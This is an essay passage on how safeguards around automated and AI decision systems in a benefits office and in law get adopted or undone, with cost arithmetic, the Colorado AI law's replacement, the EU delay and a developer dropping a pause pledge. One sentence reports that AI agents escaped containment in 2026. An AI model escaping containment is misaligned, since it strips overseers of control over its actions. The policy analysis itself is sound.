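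Discovering a flaw does change the conditions, because it raises the risk of using the system. But an organisation may count only the risks it bears itself. A caseworker who earns 50,000 a year and decides 2,000 claims costs the benefits office 25 per claim. Suppose the model costs 2 per claim, and its mistakes cost the office another 3 and claimants 30. If we leave aside caseworkers' mistakes, the office compares 5 with 25 and keeps the model. If it also counted claimants' losses, the model would cost 35 per claim, more than the caseworker.

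Competition strengthens this incentive. A firm that goes back to human decisions may lose customers to a cheaper rival that keeps the flawed system. A benefits office has no rival, but its ministry may compare costs across regions, and an office that dropped the model would look five times as expensive as its neighbours. A rule that made every region drop the model at the same time would remove that contrast.

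As with votes on sunset clauses, the people who gain from a system are better organised than the people it harms. A supplier that expects another 6 million in profit could sensibly spend millions defending its contract. The claimants lost 20 million between them, but none would spend more than the 2,000 she lost, and most have never met. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the office dropped the model, the officials who bought it would also have to admit a mistake, and the people who run it might lose their jobs.

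Action is still possible. Redden and colleagues found 61 cancelled government projects, and Victoria Legal Aid helped end Robodebt by taking individual cases to court. People with authority are more likely to act when someone has both the money and a reason to keep pressing them.

### When a safeguard removes a sound system

The basic test of whether a safeguard is worth its cost counted only the benefit of removing flawed systems. A fuller test also subtracts the harm from removing sound ones. Let w be the chance that people wrongly reverse a sound system, and G the benefit they lose by doing so. They also pay the cost of reversal, k. The safeguard is then worth having if

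p · u · (L − k) − (1 − p) · w · (G + k) > c.

With w at 0.1, G at 10 million and the earlier values for the rest, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × (10 + 5) = 1.05 million. If the office uses the safeguard in one out of five cases where it should, the expected gain is 0.9 million, so even a free safeguard would leave the office worse off. A safeguard that costs 2 million now breaks even if the office uses it in 68% of the cases where it should, up from 44%.

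On these figures, people must be at least 2.3 times as likely to reverse a flawed system as a sound one for the safeguard to do any good. Random checks and swap tests help because they let people tell flawed systems from sound ones. A sunset clause makes both kinds of reversal more likely. Suppose again that three veto holders decide independently, and that each has a 10% chance of wanting to remove a sound system. The table gives the expected net benefit in millions, before subtracting the safeguard's own cost.

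| Chance that each wants a flawed system gone | Ordinary repeal | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 3.27 | 1.65 |

A sunset clause works better than ordinary repeal when the veto holders often miss flaws, and worse when they nearly always recognise them. Good evidence helps them recognise flaws, so it makes automatic expiry less necessary.

Cheaper reversal also has mixed effects. If its cost falls from 5 million to 2 million, a safeguard that the office uses one time in five goes from a net loss of 0.15 million to a net gain of 0.24 million. But people may reverse things more casually when it costs less. If w rises to 0.15 as a result, the safeguard again loses money, this time 0.18 million.

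### Undoing safeguards on AI

People can also reverse the laws and promises that restrain AI. In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions. According to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), he almost immediately joined the bill's main sponsor and the attorney general in signing a letter that promised to change it. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, by 34 votes to 1 in the state senate. The new version kept a duty to tell people about automated decisions and a right to human review. It dropped the requirements to assess a system's impact, run a risk-management programme and disclose how an organisation guards against discrimination.

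Business groups had argued that compliance would cost too much, that the definitions were too broad and that investment would go to other states, according to Mondaq. Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026) describes a wider worry about companies leaving, which grew when Palantir announced a move from Denver to Miami, though this doesn't show that the AI law caused the move. The federal government added pressure in December 2025, when a White House order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026).

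The sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that his original law was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. An alliance of labour and consumer groups called the replacement a good first step. Colorado replaced the original law before it took effect, so nobody knows whether its costs or protections would have been as large as people claimed, or whether the state corrected a mistake or discarded a useful law.

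The European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems instead of replacing them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, instead of August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. That is a fair reason, since a firm can't easily comply with a duty nobody has spelled out. The same amendments also added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery. But the delay leaves people without the protections for longer, and firms that prepared on time gain nothing from doing so.

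Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But every developer can say this about the others, so a promise with this exception stops applying when competition makes it most useful.

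Fear of falling behind played a part in Colorado's decision and in Anthropic's. The same fear makes organisations slow to give up a flawed AI system, so competition can make people both less likely to use a safeguard and more likely to remove it.

### Commitment and flexibility

A rule that lawmakers can easily drop may lose its effect before they drop it. Suppose a company can prepare for a new AI law now for 1 million, or wait and prepare in a hurry for 1.5 million if the law takes effect. Preparing now is cheaper only if the company thinks the law has more than a two-in-three chance of taking effect. If most companies doubt that, few will prepare, which gives lawmakers a reason for another delay.

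*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make rival countries believe its promises about powerful AI, but its distinctions apply to smaller institutions too. "Tying hands" means making a promise more damaging to break, for example by making it in public. A "foreclosure guarantee" makes the promise difficult or impossible to break. The benefits office would tie its hands by announcing that it will never refuse a claim on a score alone. Software that can't issue a refusal without a caseworker's decision comes closer to a foreclosure guarantee, although someone could rewrite the software.

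Patell and Guest also explain why promises weaken. The temptation to break a promise can come to exceed the penalty, and new leaders may not share the aims of those who made it. A company's voluntary pledge is especially vulnerable to both problems because the company can rewrite it without anyone else's consent.

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments avoid overregulating AI now while preparing to regulate it well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, in ways nobody can predict, and that governments need years to build the expertise to respond. They therefore want governments to require AI developers to report on their models, and to protect whistleblowers, test models, improve security and hire many more experts. The strategy is "radical" because governments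 would spend almost unlimited money on these preparations.

Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered banning states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock objected that Congress probably wouldn't lift such a ban or pass a federal law to fill the gap, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

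A government can also commit to act once a condition is met. LawAI (2026) describes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In one example, a limit on exporting certain AI models would begin a month after officials found that software could identify the covered models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per check. In principle this reassures both sides, because businesses avoid an early burden and supporters of regulation are promised it will come. But LawAI concedes that nothing in the example forces an official to make the finding, so an administration that disliked the rule could delay it indefinitely.

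Radical optionality also treats waiting as the choice that keeps options open, which is only partly true. In Fisher's model, the planner waits before doing something permanent to the land. But while a government waits to regulate, offices can keep adopting AI, and each year of adoption may make their systems harder to remove. Michigan's fraud system lasted for years after people had exposed its errors. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to change once it exists, but Colorado's law was gone before it took effect.

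This objection does not undermine their proposals for gathering information, because knowing more helps whether a government regulates early or late. But governments still have to act on the information. In August 2026, after several organisations disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones. Whether governments respond will be a better test of the strategy than how much they spend on preparation.

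### What a new government inherits

If officials can easily adjust an AI system, so can the next government's officials. Suppose a new government wants to delay benefits in districts that voted against it. If a hundred caseworkers made the decisions, it would have to persuade many of them, and any one could refuse or tell a journalist. With a scoring model, a few people could add a check on some characteristic common in those districts and reword it until the office's lawyers approved it.

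Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this danger mathematically. To use AI lawfully, an agency sets up standard tests and records that determine which actions pass review. This makes open abuse easier to catch. But insiders can also learn from the tests where the limits are, so a government with bad intentions can try different versions of an action until one passes.

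Suppose AI-assisted review covers 200 kinds of decision, and officials can try 20 versions of a harmful change for each. Suppose also that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing review and lasting long enough to do serious damage. The chance that at least one of the 4,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Limiting officials to two attempts per kind of decision reduces that chance to 33%. If courts and appeals also reverse half of the harmful changes before they do much damage, the chance falls to 18%.

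In Peterson's model, standard procedures at first do more to prevent open abuse than to help insiders, but this can reverse as an agency standardises further. A later democratic government may then undo only part of the system, because further repairs don't seem worthwhile. Peterson predicts, for example, more contested but procedurally correct actions after a change of government in agencies that rely heavily on AI. Researchers could test such predictions, but Peterson doesn't. Peterson also doesn't argue against keeping records, since auditing by itself lowers the risk in the model.

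The argument applies more to some safeguards for reversibility than to others. Separate modules and adjustable thresholds make good and bad changes equally easy. Appeals mostly hinder an abusive government, if it doesn't control the reviewers. Caseworkers who can decide claims themselves can also refuse to cooperate with such a government. An agency can reduce the danger by limiting how many times rule writers can run new rules against the compliance tests, and by having a separate body approve the rules before they take effect.

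### What should be harder to reverse

These objections suggest that it should be easy to take power away from an AI system, and harder to give it more power or remove the protections around it. The benefits office might do this in the following ways.

| Change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Suspend the model or stop using its score | The head of the office, within a day |
| Replace the model with another version | The head of the office, after a swap test |
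| Let the score delay or refuse more payments | The ministry, after publishing reasons and evidence |
| End appeals, random checks or record-keeping | The legislature, after an independent review and a year's notice |

Suspending the model is easy only if the manual fallback works, so the budget for practice days needs protection too. *Policy myopia* suggests that a legislature should be able to change such budgets only by a supermajority, and accepts that some of the money would be wasted. In its simulation, independently protected funding delays the reversibility threshold to about 38 years, compared with 25 for appeal registers and similar measures. These numbers are as uncertain as the rest of the simulation, but training is an obvious thing to cut when the model is working well.

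Decisions that people have relied on should also become harder to reverse with time. If the office finds that an old version of the model overpaid some claimants, it can correct future payments at once. Claimants who answered every question honestly will have spent the money, so after a year or two the office should let them keep it.

Protections can also be flawed, so a legislature should still be able to remove them. It could require that a protection run for a year, and that someone measure its costs and effects, before a vote to repeal it. Under that rule, Colorado would have had to try its original law first. Businesses would have paid to comply for a year with duties that lawmakers might then have dropped, but the state would have known the law's effects before deciding whether to repeal it.
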